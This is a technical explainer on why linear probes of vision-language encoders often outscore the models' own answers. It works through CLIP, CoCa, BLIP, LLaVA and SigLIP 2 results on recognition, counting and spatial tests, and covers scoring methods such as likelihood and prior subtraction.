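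This ordering splits the gap between probing and matching into two parts. The difference between the best probe on v and the best probe on Pv is what the projection loses. In the CLIP model of the counting test, P reduces 1,024 numbers to 768, so it must erase at least 256 directions. The difference between the best probe on Pv and matching comes from the captions, whose weights do not use information still present in the shared space.

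### A worked example with two captions

Suppose an image vector in the shared space has three coordinates, (1, y, s). The first coordinate is 1 for every image. The coordinate y is −0.3 for two cats and 0.3 for three cats, and s is −0.3 for an indoor background and 0.3 for an outdoor one. Each count appears equally often with each background. The caption "two cats" has the vector (1, 0, −0.1), and "three cats" has (1, 0, 0.1). Both caption vectors are slightly longer than 1, but their lengths are equal, so this doesn't affect the ranking.

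| Picture | Image vector | Similarity to "two cats" | Similarity to "three cats" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats, indoors | (1, −0.3, −0.3) | 0.943 | 0.889 | Two (right) |
| Two cats, outdoors | (1, −0.3, 0.3) | 0.889 | 0.943 | Three (wrong) |
| Three cats, indoors | (1, 0.3, −0.3) | 0.943 | 0.889 | Two (wrong) |
| Three cats, outdoors | (1, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.889 | 0.943 | Three (right) |

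Matching scores 50%, no better than guessing, because the captions differ by (0, 0, 0.2). The dot product of that difference with any image vector is 0.2s, so the answer depends only on the background. A linear probe scores 100% because it can put all its weight on the second coordinate, y, which is positive for three cats and negative for two.

Swapping the last two coordinates of each caption vector gives (1, −0.1, 0) for "two cats" and (1, 0.1, 0) for "three cats". The difference is now (0, 0.2, 0), so the answer depends only on y, and matching scores 100% as well, with the image vectors unchanged. Swapping the same two coordinates of the image vectors instead would work equally well, which is why a learned linear map on either side can sometimes fix matching.

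The example also shows that a matching score can be high for the wrong reason. If 80% of the three-cat pictures were outdoors and 80% of the two-cat pictures were indoors, the original captions would score 80% even if the count were ignored. If those proportions were reversed, they would score 20%, far below chance.

### When a trained probe can score lower than matching

The inequality applies to the best possible linear probe, and a trained probe may do worse. One labelled picture per class isn't enough to determine which features define the class. If the only example of "three cats" shows them on a red sofa, the colour red may fit the label as well as the count does. Radford and colleagues make this point about learning from few examples, and note that a caption, by contrast, names the concept directly. Training also minimises cross-entropy loss, often with a penalty on large weights,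 and the classifier with the lowest loss isn't always the most accurate.

The inequality also requires both methods to start from the same vector. In Chandhok and colleagues' comparison, the probe used averaged vectors, while CLIP's matching used the class token. Self-attention can gather information into the class token that averaging dilutes, so matching could in principle beat every linear probe on the averaged vectors. The probe still did much better on counting, but the inequality did not guarantee that result.

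The best probe for one kind of picture may not be the best for another. A classifier trained on photographs can rely on textures that are missing from drawings. Image-text matching is itself a linear classifier, so some linear classifier must do at least as well as matching does on drawings, but training on photographs may not find it.

### Zero-shot CLIP and probes in 2021

Radford and colleagues trained their probes on v, the vector that matching also starts from, so their probing and matching results use the same pooling. They fitted a logistic regression for each dataset and used validation images to choose the penalty on the weights.

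Matching often outperformed probes trained on few labels. Averaged over datasets, zero-shot CLIP performed as well as a probe trained on four labelled pictures per class. On ImageNet, it performed as well as a probe trained on 16 per class, or 16,000 labelled pictures. The number of labelled pictures per class that a probe needed to equal matching ranged from less than one on Oxford Flowers and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, to an estimated 184 on a test of facial expressions. Radford and colleagues also tried to combine the two methods by penalising a few-shot probe for moving away from the caption weights. The best penalty was often so strong that the probe reproduced matching.

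When trained on all the labels, a linear probe on the largest CLIP model, which processes 336-pixel images, scored higher than matching on all 27 datasets, by a median of 13.8 points. The differences ranged from 0.3 points on STL-10, which has ten common kinds of animal and vehicle, to 47.3 on a KITTI test of how far away the nearest vehicle is. Matching scored 21.9% on the KITTI test, below the 25% expected from guessing among its four answers. On MNIST's handwritten digits, matching scored about 88%, below the 92.5% of a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. A probe on CLIP's features scored 99.2%, so the features separated the digits well, but matching with captions used them poorly.

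One of the 27 tests also involved counting, using CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes, with eight possible counts. The probe scored 60.3% after training on 2,000 scenes, while matching scored 24.8% and guessing would give 12.5%. The two scores can respond very differently to a better image encoder. Across the four CLIP models built on vision transformers, from smallest to largest, the counting probe improved from 52.1% to 60.3%, but matching stayed between 23.4% and 24.8%. On the KITTI test, the probe improved slightly across the same models, from 66.2% to 69.2%, while matching fell from 39.4% to 21.9%.

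### Results for newer encoders

Matching has improved greatly since CLIP, and the gap on object recognition has shrunk. *Perception Encoder* (2025) gives matching scores for the largest SigLIP 2 model, and *DINOv3* (2025) gives scores for linear probes on it:

| Test | CLIP matching | CLIP probe | Gap | SigLIP 2 matching | SigLIP 2 probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 76.2% | 85.4% | 9.2 | 85.0% | 89.1% | 4.1 |
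| Stanford Cars (196 models) | 78.8% | 91.5% | 12.7 | 95.9% | 96.5% | 0.6 |
| Oxford Flowers (102 species) | 78.3% | 99.2% | 20.9 | 91.5% | 99.7% | 8.2 |
| FGVC Aircraft (100 variants) | 37.2% | 71.6% | 34.4 | 73.6% | 88.7% | 15.1 |

The SigLIP 2 probes had the advantage of larger images, 512 pixels wide instead of the 384 used for matching. On ImageNet this probably accounts for only a few tenths of a point, because Tschannen and colleagues found that the same increase raised matching accuracy from 84.1% to 84.3% in a smaller SigLIP 2 model. That model has 400 million weights, while the largest has one billion. Image size may matter more for aircraft, where small details distinguish variants.

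The gap between probing and matching narrows mostly because matching improves. From CLIP to SigLIP 2, accuracy on Stanford Cars rose 5 points with the linear probe and 17 points with matching. A linear classifier could already separate most of the car models using CLIP's features, so much of the improvement in matching comes from the captions picking out those differences better.

Which method scores higher still depends on the number of labels. Tschannen and colleagues also trained a classifier on ten labelled ImageNet pictures per category. It scored below matching at every model size, by 7.4 points for the smallest model and 2.5 points for the largest (82.5% against 85.0%). The probe in *DINOv3*, which was trained on the whole training set, scored 89.1%.

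The kind of test picture matters as well. The two papers allow the same comparison for PE-core G, a contrastive model that *Perception Encoder* introduces, this time with 448-pixel images for both methods. Here the probe was trained only on ImageNet's own training pictures:

| Test pictures | Matching | ImageNet-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 85.4% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 80.2% | 81.6% |
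| ImageNet-A (deliberately difficult photographs) | 92.6% | 89.0% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 96.5% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 76.5% | 71.9% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 88.2% | 80.2% |

The probe scores higher on photographs like those it was trained on, and matching scores higher on the four test sets that differ most from them. Some of the difference may come from how each paper ran its tests, but SigLIP 2 shows the same pattern, and Radford and colleagues had found it for CLIP on most such test sets. Part of what a probe learns from labels is therefore specific to the collection it was trained on, and this part raises its score on test sets drawn from that collection.

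### How much of a gap to expect by construction

In any contrastive model, a probe should score at least as high as matching if it has plenty of labels, uses the same vector as matching, and is tested on images like those it was trained on. A higher probe score alone is therefore not evidence of a fault in how the model connects images with text. A lower probe score would suggest that the probe had too few labels, unsuitable pooling, or test images unlike its training images.

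In this construction, the gap can be anything from zero to the 50 points of the worked example. For the largest CLIP model, the gap was 2.1 points on photographs of food, 9.2 on ImageNet and 35.5 on CLEVR counting. The image encoder, projection and text encoder were the same in all three cases. The mathematics doesn't require captions for counts to work so much worse than captions for dishes, so the explanation has to come from CLIP's training or its captions.

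In Chandhok and colleagues' comparison, the probe led by 44.5 points on counting. The labels explain why the probe should lead, and the difference in pooling may have increased or reduced its lead. Pooling is unlikely to account for most of the gap, because Radford and colleagues' probe still led by 35.5 points on CLEVR, where they used the same vector for both methods and less than a tenth as many labelled scenes.

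## What counts as a response in hybrid and encoder-decoder models

Unlike CLIP, which can answer only by similarity matching, hybrid and encoder-decoder models can answer in several ways. The same model can score close to chance with one kind of answer and above 90% with another, so the size of its probe-response gap depends on which kind the researcher scores.

### CoCa's two losses and the answers they allow

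CoCa's training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = λ_Con · L_Con + λ_Cap · L_Cap

The contrastive loss L_Con works as in CLIP. The captioning loss L_Cap trains the decoder to predict each token of the caption y from the picture x and the tokens before it:

L_Cap = −Σ_t ln P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x)

Yu and colleagues set λ_Con to 1 and λ_Cap to 2 after a small experiment in which this 1:2 ratio worked slightly better than 1:1 or 2:1.

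CoCa's contrastive loss trains it for similarity matching, and its captioning loss also makes it possible to answer by likelihood scoring. The researcher gives the decoder each candidate caption and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens to get P(y | x), the probability that the decoder would write caption y for image x. The candidate with the highest probability is the answer.

Suppose the candidates are "There are two cats" and "There are three cats". Both begin with "There are", so the comparison depends almost entirely on the probabilities of "two" and "three" as the next word. The decoder can use 256 image vectors to compute these probabilities. In similarity matching, the number word contributes only to a single vector for the whole caption, which CoCa compares with a single image vector. CoCa's default design produces this image vector by pooling the 256 vectors again, so it cannot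 contain any information that they lack.

Likelihood scoring takes more computation than matching because the decoder must run separately for each image-caption pair. Yu and colleagues used matching for their zero-shot tests and left out the captioning layers. They used those layers for visual question answering, but first trained the model on labelled questions, so that result is not zero-shot.

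### The matching heads of ALBEF and BLIP-2

ALBEF's training minimizes the sum of three equally weighted losses. The first is contrastive. The second trains the fusion encoder to predict a hidden 15% of a caption's words from the picture and the remaining words. The third trains a matching head, the classifier on the fusion encoder's output that estimates whether a picture and a text belong together.

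Li and colleagues train the head on pictures paired with wrong captions from the same batch, favouring captions with a high cosine similarity to the picture. These are the mismatches that similarity matching is most likely to get wrong.

In their retrieval tests, Li and colleagues ranked all candidates by cosine similarity, then re-ranked the best with the matching head. They fine-tuned ALBEF on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, and measured how often the right result was in the top one, five or ten. Averaged over these three cut-offs, similarity alone found the right photograph for 90.95% of captions. Re-ranking the top 128 raised this to 93.99%, eliminating a third of the misses.

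The similarity score and the matching head also differ in how well they connect words to image regions. In the RefCOCO+ test, the model has to find the part of a picture that a phrase describes. Li and colleagues computed heat maps showing which image regions most affected each score. On one of the test sets, the maps for the similarity score led to the right region 60.1% of the time, and those for the matching head 65.9%.

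BLIP-2 has a matching head too, but only in the first of its two training stages, before the language model is attached. In this stage the Q-Former processes text as well as its 32 query vectors. Li and colleagues train it with three losses, each of which lets the queries and the text exchange information in a different way:

| Loss | Flow of information | Score for a picture and a text |
|---|---|---|
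| Contrastive | None between queries and text | Highest similarity between any of the 32 query vectors and the text vector |
| Matching | Both ways between queries and text | Average of 32 classifier outputs, one for each query |
| Text generation | From queries to text, and from earlier words to later ones | Probability of the text |

The second stage connects the Q-Former to a frozen language model and uses only a text-generation loss. BLIP-2 can therefore answer in four ways: by image-text similarity, with its matching head, by text likelihood in the Q-Former, or through the language model. Chandhok and colleagues scored the text that the language model generated.

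With enough labels, a linear probe should score at least as high as CLIP's matching. However, matching heads and decoders are nonlinear, and BLIP-2's similarity score takes the highest of 32 values, so their responses can be more accurate than the best linear probe on the same features.

### One model scored in several ways

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, compared different scores from a single model, BLIP, the 2022 predecessor of BLIP-2. Like BLIP-2, it was trained with contrastive, matching and captioning losses. They measured likelihood as the average log-probability per token, which they call the VisualGPTScore, so that long captions would not score lower merely for having more tokens. As a blind baseline, they replaced the image with random noise and scored the captions again.

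The tests come from ARO and SugarCrepe. In ARO, the model must pick the true caption over versions with swapped relations or attributes, or with scrambled word order. A language model helped write SugarCrepe's wrong captions so that they would sound natural.

| Test | Guessing | Cosine similarity | Matching head | Likelihood | Likelihood with noise image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, word order (COCO captions) | 20.0% | 34.3% | 45.1% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
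| ARO, relations | 50.0% | 63.1% | 58.7% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| ARO, attributes | 50.0% | 81.6% | 90.3% | 95.3% | 80.7% |
| SugarCrepe, exchanged words | 50.0% | 73.8% | 81.3% | 91.0% | 77.1% |
| SugarCrepe, added details | 50.0% | 85.7% | 87.6% | 91.0% | 70.9% |

BLIP's word-order score rises by 65 points when likelihood replaces cosine similarity, but the blind baseline is almost as high. A scrambled caption such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water" is improbable English, so the decoder can give it a low likelihood without any picture. The result shows that BLIP's decoder distinguishes normal from scrambled sentences, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model connects word order with the scene. The attribute test and SugarCrepe are more informative because the picture adds 14 to 20 points to the blind baseline on them.

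Chandhok and colleagues did not test ALBEF's matching head or CoCa's captioning layers. BLIP's results suggest that using these components could change the two models' scores considerably, but not always upwards. BLIP's matching head scored 8.7 points higher than cosine similarity on attributes and 4.4 points lower on relations. A low response score for ALBEF in the 2025 comparison is therefore evidence about the matching method tested and does not show what the whole model can do.

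### Subtracting the text-only prior

Some captions are more probable than others whatever the picture shows. Their probability without a picture, P(t), is the text-only prior. Lin and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out when a researcher should remove it. They assume that pictures of a given thing look the same in the training data and the test, while the frequencies of the captions may differ. For a text t and an image i, this gives

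P_test(t | i) ∝ P_train(t | i) · P_test(t) / P_train(t)

If captions are as common in the test as in training, the last two factors cancel and the plain likelihood is the best score. If all captions in the test are equally common, P_test(t) is a constant, and the best score is the likelihood divided by the prior. A number α between 0 and 1 covers the cases in between:

score = ln P(t | i) − α · ln P(t)

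Suppose a photograph shows people posing in a kitchen. The decoder gives "people are cooking in a kitchen" a probability of 0.004 and "people are posing in a kitchen" 0.003, so choosing the more likely caption gives the wrong answer. Without the picture, the captions have prior probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0005. Dividing each caption's probability by its prior gives 2 for "cooking" and 6 for "posing", so this score selects the correct caption.

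Lin and colleagues estimate the prior by averaging the caption's probability over a few noise images. On ImageNet, where the candidates are the 1,000 class names, BLIP's accuracy rose from 18.6% with plain likelihood to 36.2% with α = 1. It reached 40.0% with α = 0.67, which they chose using one labelled picture per class. BLIP's matching head scored 37.4%.

The prior caused errors even on BLIP's own training data, where plain likelihood should in theory work best. On 1,000 training pairs, plain likelihood picked the right caption for a picture only 37.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the best α. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model overestimates the probability of common captions. When they instead fixed the caption and compared pictures, plain likelihood picked the right picture 93.1% of the time. The prior cannot affect that choice, since the caption is the same for every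 picture. The decoder therefore had the information needed to match most of these pairs, but the prior led to wrong choices when the captions differed.

Full subtraction (α = 1) can also overcorrect. On ARO's word-order test, it reduced BLIP's accuracy from 99.4% to 32.4%. Part of this drop comes from removing the language cue that had made the test easy. But full subtraction also tends to favour rare texts, and scrambled captions are very rare, so 32.4% may understate how much the picture contributes.

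Some tests are designed so that a model can't score by ignoring the pictures. Winoground presents two pictures and two captions, and a model gets a point only if it chooses the right caption for both pictures. A model that ignores the pictures chooses the same caption twice and gets no points, while random guessing would score 25%. A larger LLaVA-1.5 model scored 36.3% with likelihood scoring, and 44.3% after subtracting a prior computed from a single noise image.

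The prior may include knowledge about the visual world as well as the frequency of phrases. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports that language models trained only on text acquire such knowledge and can do some visual tasks without having processed an image. A blind baseline is therefore useful for encoder-decoder models even when every answer option is natural English.

### Free text, multiple choice and likelihood

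A language decoder can also write its answer freely, so the researcher needs a rule for deciding whether the text is right. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) asked models what type of object a picture showed and counted an answer as correct if it contained the exact class name. Under this rule, "dog" is wrong for a picture of a beagle, and so are synonyms of the class name.

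The scoring is especially strict for Stanford Cars, whose class names combine the make and model with details such as the year. All ten models, including GPT-4, scored between 0.0% and 0.3% on this dataset. When the prompt listed the possible names, GPT-4 scored 58.2% and Gemini Pro 66.6%, so their earlier scores near zero must have come largely from not having the list of accepted names.

Listing the options makes the task multiple choice. For this format, Chandhok and colleagues accept the closest option, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. But a list can be too long for a model to process. Most of the open models that Zhang and colleagues tested were limited to about 4,000 tokens, too few for the 1,000 class names in ImageNet.

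Likelihood scoring avoids both problems, because it ranks the class names without requiring the model to write any of them or receive them all in one prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared it with free generation for LLaVA-1.5, in the version with 7 billion weights, and for BLIP-2:

| Scoring method | LLaVA-1.5, ImageNet | LLaVA-1.5, Stanford Cars | BLIP-2, ImageNet | BLIP-2, Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
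| Free generation | 22.8% | 0.0% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Likelihood, summed over tokens | 34.8% | 26.7% | 21.0% | 48.8% |
| Likelihood, averaged over tokens | 35.3% | 18.2% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Averaged likelihood with guidance | 47.6% | 48.8% | 38.7% | 69.2% |

Summing and averaging token log-probabilities can rank class names differently because the names differ in length. Suppose the decoder gives the one-token name "hamster" a probability of 0.20. For "guinea pig", it gives "guinea" 0.05 and then "pig" 0.99, since little else follows "guinea". Summing the log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so "guinea pig" scores 0.0495 and ranks below "hamster". Averaging them gives "guinea pig" the equivalent of √0.0495 ≈ 0.22 per token, which puts it first. Averaging favours names whose later tokens are easy to guess from the earlier ones. Car names often have such endings, which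 may be why BLIP-2 fell from 48.8% to 1.2%.

Guidance is another way of subtracting the text-only prior. The score for each class name c, given the image i and the prompt q, is

t · s(c | i, q) + (1 − t) · s(c | q)

where s is the model's score with or without the image, and t sets the strength of the guidance. When t is greater than 1, the second term is negative. If s is a log-probability, dividing the whole expression by t gives Lin and colleagues' formula with α = (t − 1)/t, so t = 2 corresponds to α = 0.5.

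LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ImageNet is more than twice as high with guidance as with free generation, although the weights and images are the same. This change in scoring alone would shrink a probe-response gap by 24.8 points, and BLIP-2's gap on Stanford Cars by 69.2 points. CLIP's own matching, with the same image encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, still scored higher on ImageNet, at 74.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to a lack of classification examples in LLaVA's training.

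Free generation measures the answers a user would receive, while likelihood with guidance comes closer to measuring how much the image changes the relative probabilities the decoder assigns to known options. A model can score well on likelihood with guidance and still give users poor answers.

### Wording, order and number of options

Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompt wording has limited influence, because three versions of the question changed ImageNet accuracy by no more than about three points. Some of their other results show larger effects. On Oxford Flowers, for example, one rewording raised BLIP-2's accuracy from 27.0% to 38.8%.

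The order of the options had a still larger effect on BLIP-2. On Caltech-101, a set of pictures of common objects, it scored 53.8% when the prompt listed the class names in the dataset's order, 22.3% when the order was random, and 46.9% without a list. LLaVA-1.5 was less sensitive, scoring 70.5% with the fixed order and 62.1% with a random one. Order does not affect a linear probe or CLIP's matching, so a multiple-choice score adds a source of error unrelated to the image.

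To measure the effect of the number of options, Zhang and colleagues paired each ImageNet picture with a random selection of class names that always included the right one. LLaVA-1.5 scored 46 points below CLIP with 100 names, but only 6 points below with two. The ratio of their errors grew, however, with LLaVA-1.5 making 7.3 times as many errors as CLIP with 100 names and 23.9 times as many with two. Together, these figures imply error rates of roughly 53% for LLaVA-1.5 and 7% for CLIP with 100 names, and 6% and 0.3% with two.

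Gaps in percentage points tend to be smaller when a test has few options, partly because guessing earns a higher score. Chandhok and colleagues' counting test has four options, while their dog breed and bird species tests have 15, so the gaps on these tasks are not directly comparable in size.

### Whether a captioning loss changes the visual features

The captioning loss trains a decoder that can give another kind of answer, but it could also change the image encoder's features. If it does, probe results would differ between captioning and contrastive models for reasons unrelated to the response. To test this, researchers have to train both kinds of model on the same data.

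In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained captioning models and CLIP-style models on the same billion image-text pairs, with nearly equal computation. Their best captioner, CapPa, has an image encoder and a text decoder but no contrastive loss. For 75% of its training examples, the decoder must predict all the words of a caption at once from the image alone, whereas in ordinary captioning it can guess many later words from the earlier ones.

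They then froze the image encoders and trained the same kinds of new component on each. For their larger models, the results were:

| Component trained on the frozen encoder | Test | CapPa | Contrastive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ten labels per class | ImageNet | 70.6% | 69.8% |
| Linear probe, ten labels per class | CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| Linear probe, ten labels per class | Oxford Pets | 92.6% | 87.7% |
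| Text encoder for matching | ImageNet | 77.5% | 76.6% |
| Text decoder | VQAv2 (general questions) | 70.9% | 68.5% |
| Text decoder | OCR-VQA (questions about text in pictures) | 65.6% | 61.3% |

The training objective affects the features, but scores differ by only a few points in most of these tests. CapPa's image encoder had no contrastive training, yet once a text encoder was trained to fit its frozen features, it matched pictures to ImageNet names slightly better than the contrastive model did. Good matching therefore doesn't require an image encoder that was itself trained by matching.

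The choice of probe also affects this comparison. With all of ImageNet's training labels, the captioning encoders scored lower than the contrastive one under a linear probe, but the difference almost vanished with a learned attention layer. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that contrastive training makes the averaged features easy to separate linearly because its loss acts on an average of the encoder's output. A captioner's decoder uses cross-attention to take information from the separate patch vectors, so its training does not favour a linearly separable average. Chandhok and colleagues used a linear probe on averaged features, which may therefore favour contrastive encoders.

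The models differed far more on word order. On ARO's test with scrambled COCO captions, CapPa scored 98.8% and the contrastive model 37.0%. But CapPa's score is based on likelihood and the contrastive model's on cosine similarity, so the scores reflect different kinds of response as well as different features. A decoder that Tschannen and colleagues trained without any images scored 98.7%, so CapPa's visual features contributed almost nothing to this result.

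SugarCrepe offers better evidence. When the wrong caption had swapped words, a plain captioner without CapPa's parallel prediction scored 84.0% and the contrastive model scored 63.2%. Tschannen and colleagues treat this as strong evidence for captioning because blind models do no better than chance on SugarCrepe. Lin and colleagues' results weaken that argument, since BLIP's decoder scored 77.1% on the same kind of test with only noise as its image. The relevant blind baseline is the captioner's own decoder without a picture, because a different text-only model may perform much worse.

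Another part of SugarCrepe creates the wrong caption by adding a false detail to the right one. The captioner scored 98.9% on this part, and the contrastive model scored 81.9%. Because the wrong caption is longer, a likelihood summed over tokens tends to be higher for the right caption regardless of the picture. If the captioner was scored with a summed likelihood, some of its lead comes from caption length.

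In an experiment with a reduced CoCa, Yu and colleagues found that adding a captioning loss to a contrastive one raised matching accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 70.7% to 71.6%. On visual question answering, the score rose from 59.2% to 69.0%, and captioning alone gave 68.9%. This larger gain again doesn't separate the effect of the features from that of the response method, because the contrastive-only model had no layers for combining picture and question, and they had to be added afterwards.

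SigLIP 2, from 2025, also combines matching with captioning. During training, a decoder attached to the patch vectors writes captions, predicts where described objects are and describes marked regions. Tschannen and colleagues report that a large model with 256-pixel images reached 82.5% matching accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.5% for the original SigLIP. The accuracy of a classifier trained on ten labels per class rose from 76.8% to 78.8%. The decoder may have contributed to both gains, but SigLIP 2 also changed the training data and added two losses that use only images, so the comparison cannot isolate the decoder's effect.

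The released version of SigLIP 2 does not include the decoder. Researchers can probe features that a captioning loss helped to shape, but they cannot score the captions. They can test the model by matching images with text, or attach a separate language model to generate answers, though that model's training also affects the answers.

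## Probe and response scores of seven models compared

Chandhok and colleagues applied the same probing procedure to seven models and compared the probes with each model's answers. On object recognition and counting, a probe on the image encoder's output scored higher than the model's answers for all seven models. On spatial relations, such as whether a dog is to the left of a cat or above it, LLaVA-1.5's answers scored higher than the probe.

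### Models, tests and measuring points

Probing requires access to a model's features, so the comparison includes only open models. CLIP, CoCa and the two LLaVA models use a standard size of image encoder, ViT-L/14. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a larger encoder, and ALBEF uses a smaller one. BLIP-2 uses OPT as its language decoder, while InstructBLIP and the LLaVA models use Vicuna.

| Test | Task | Training pictures | Test pictures | Guessing |
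|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaintSkills objects | Name one of 15 objects in a computer-generated scene | 23,250 | 2,325 | 6.7% |
| Pascal VOC | Name one of 15 kinds of object in a photograph | 2,100 | 2,100 | 6.7% |
| Stanford Dogs | Name one of 15 breeds | 1,500 | 1,300 | 6.7% |
| CUB | Name one of 15 bird species | 500 | 400 | 6.7% |
| PaintSkills counting | Count one to four objects | 21,600 | 2,160 | 25% |
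| PaintSkills spatial | Choose left, right, above or below | 13,500 | 2,700 | 25% |

*DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022) introduced PaintSkills to evaluate image generators. Its simulator renders 3D objects against 13 backgrounds, with objects, counts and relations distributed evenly so that a model could not score well by exploiting common combinations.

The photographs cover 15 of Pascal VOC's 20 classes, 15 of 120 dog breeds and 15 of 200 bird species. The bird species include four auklets, four blackbirds and three albatrosses, so many of the options look alike, but choosing among 15 species is still easier than choosing among 200. The probes had 5,400 labelled scenes for each count but only about 33 labelled pictures for each bird species.

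Every model has a probe on the averaged output of its image encoder, and the four models that generate text also have probes on the averaged outputs of the projection layer and the decoder.

CLIP, CoCa and ALBEF chose among captions such as "A photo of a dog" or "Dog is to left of cat". The other four models answered questions such as "What is the spatial location of dog relative to cat?", which were followed by the answer options. For recognition, the LLaVA prompts also asked for a one-word answer. Chandhok and colleagues dropped this request for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP because it lowered those models' scores. The three matching models received CLIP's default captions, so only the models that generate text had prompts adapted to them.

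### Scores on recognition, counting and spatial relations

Each cell below gives the score of the probe on the encoder's output, followed by the response score, both in per cent. The common-object scores are averages over PaintSkills and Pascal VOC, and the fine-grained scores are averages over the dog and bird tests. All decoders have 7 billion weights except the one in the 13-billion version of LLaVA-1.5.

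| Model | Common objects | Breeds and species | Counting | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.9 / 96.0 | 94.5 / 77.5 | 93.5 / 49.0 | 47.5 / 31.0 |
| CoCa | 98.8 / 95.3 | 94.0 / 80.8 | 91.7 / 77.0 | 48.0 / 27.3 |
| ALBEF | 98.5 / 80.7 | 82.8 / 27.9 | 78.1 / 40.0 | 47.0 / 28.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 98.6 / 48.5 | 92.8 / 16.8 | 96.6 / 25.0 | 50.4 / 25.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.0 / 84.0 | 92.9 / 12.5 | 96.6 / 82.0 | 50.4 / 26.8 |
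| LLaVA-1.5 | 98.0 / 93.6 | 92.1 / 27.3 | 93.0 / 81.0 | 50.2 / 63.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion) | – | – | 93.1 / 73.8 | 50.5 / 74.0 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 98.6 / 95.9 | 90.2 / 24.5 | 94.4 / 81.2 | 49.8 / 37.6 |

The gaps between probe and response scores vary more than the paper's summary suggests. Chandhok and colleagues report drops of at least 5% on common objects, 45% on breeds and species, and 14% on counting. In their tables, however, four of the seven models lose less than 5 points on common objects. On breeds and species, CLIP loses 17.0 points and CoCa 13.2, while the other five models, ALBEF and the four that generate text, lose 55 to 80. On counting, LLaVA-1.5 loses 12.0 points.

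BLIP-2 scored 25.0% on both counting and spatial relations, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. Chandhok and colleagues attribute its poor results to its lack of training in following instructions. Its response scores are therefore poor evidence of what it can extract from a picture.

Vicuna, given the same questions without pictures as a blind baseline, scored 8.7% on Pascal VOC, 11.6% on dogs, 7.7% on birds and 25.6% on spatial relations. There is no blind score for counting. The low scores suggest that wording and general knowledge contribute little to these four tests. LLaVA was built from Vicuna, but its decoder might score differently without pictures because it was later trained on them.

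### Where accuracy falls along the path

The additional probes show roughly where the scores drop in the models that write text:

| Model and test | Encoder probe | Projection probe | Decoder probe | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, dogs | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, counting | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| InstructBLIP, Pascal VOC | 98.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
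| InstructBLIP, birds | 92.2% | 94.0% | 60.7% | 13.0% |
| BLIP-2, counting | 96.6% | 95.3% | 26.0% | 25.0% |

The projection layer lowers the probe score by at most about 5 points on any recognition or counting test. Most of the loss occurs later, between the decoder's input and output vectors. InstructBLIP's score drops further between the output vectors and the text. A probe on its decoder identified the bird species in 60.7% of pictures, while the text gave the right species in only 13.0%.

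The decoder probe may not be independent of the text score. On counting, the two scores matched to the decimal for InstructBLIP, LLaVA-NEXT and the smaller LLaVA-1.5. When a decoder answers "3", its output vectors must represent "3" strongly enough to produce that word, so the probe may simply recover the answer. A low probe score would then show that the answers were often wrong, but not whether the decoder had lost the information or still held it in a weaker form.

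### Larger decoders and altered pictures

A larger decoder improves accuracy on some tasks and reduces it on others. LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy on dogs rose from 31.0% to 36.9% to 49.4% as its decoder grew from 7 to 13 to 34 billion parameters, while the encoder probe's accuracy stayed between 90% and 91%. The largest version still scored 41.6 points below the probe. InstructBLIP's larger decoder raised its score on dogs from 12.0% to 26.8% but lowered it on Pascal VOC from 70.0% to 66.0%. With its larger decoder, LLaVA-1.5 scored 7.2 points lower on counting and 11.0 points higher on spatial relations.

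Chandhok and colleagues also added noise, blur or snow to the Pascal VOC photographs. Averaged over seven such corruptions, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5's encoder probe fell from 96.8% to 90.8%, and that of its answers from 90.2% to 87.4%. BLIP-2's probe lost 2.8 points, while its answers changed by only 0.2. The researchers suspect that this robustness is only apparent, because the information destroyed by the corruptions was not reaching the answers even with clean photographs. Another possible explanation is that the probes were trained only on clean photographs. The paper does not state whether they were, but such probes would lose accuracy on corrupted photographs even if the features still separated the classes.

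Removing distractions widened the gap between probe and answer scores. In photographs from the COCO dataset, replacing the background with black raised LLaVA-NEXT's probe score from 77.5% to 88.3%, but its answer score only from 67.5% to 72.3%. Blurring the background raised the answer score slightly more, to 74.2%, perhaps because it preserves some of the context.

### Which scores can be compared across models

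The response scores come from two procedures, caption matching and text generation. Caption matching always produces a valid choice, while models that generate text have to understand a question and write an answer that the scoring program can match to an option. A gap in response scores between ALBEF and InstructBLIP therefore reflects differences in vision, training and answer format together.

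ALBEF also trained on fewer images than CLIP, about 14 million at most compared with 400 million. The public ViT-L/14 version of CoCa takes 224-pixel images and produces 256 patches, compared with CLIP's 576, and the two models pool their features differently for matching. The labels "contrastive", "hybrid" and "encoder-decoder" describe the training objective, but any of these other differences could raise or lower a score on its own.

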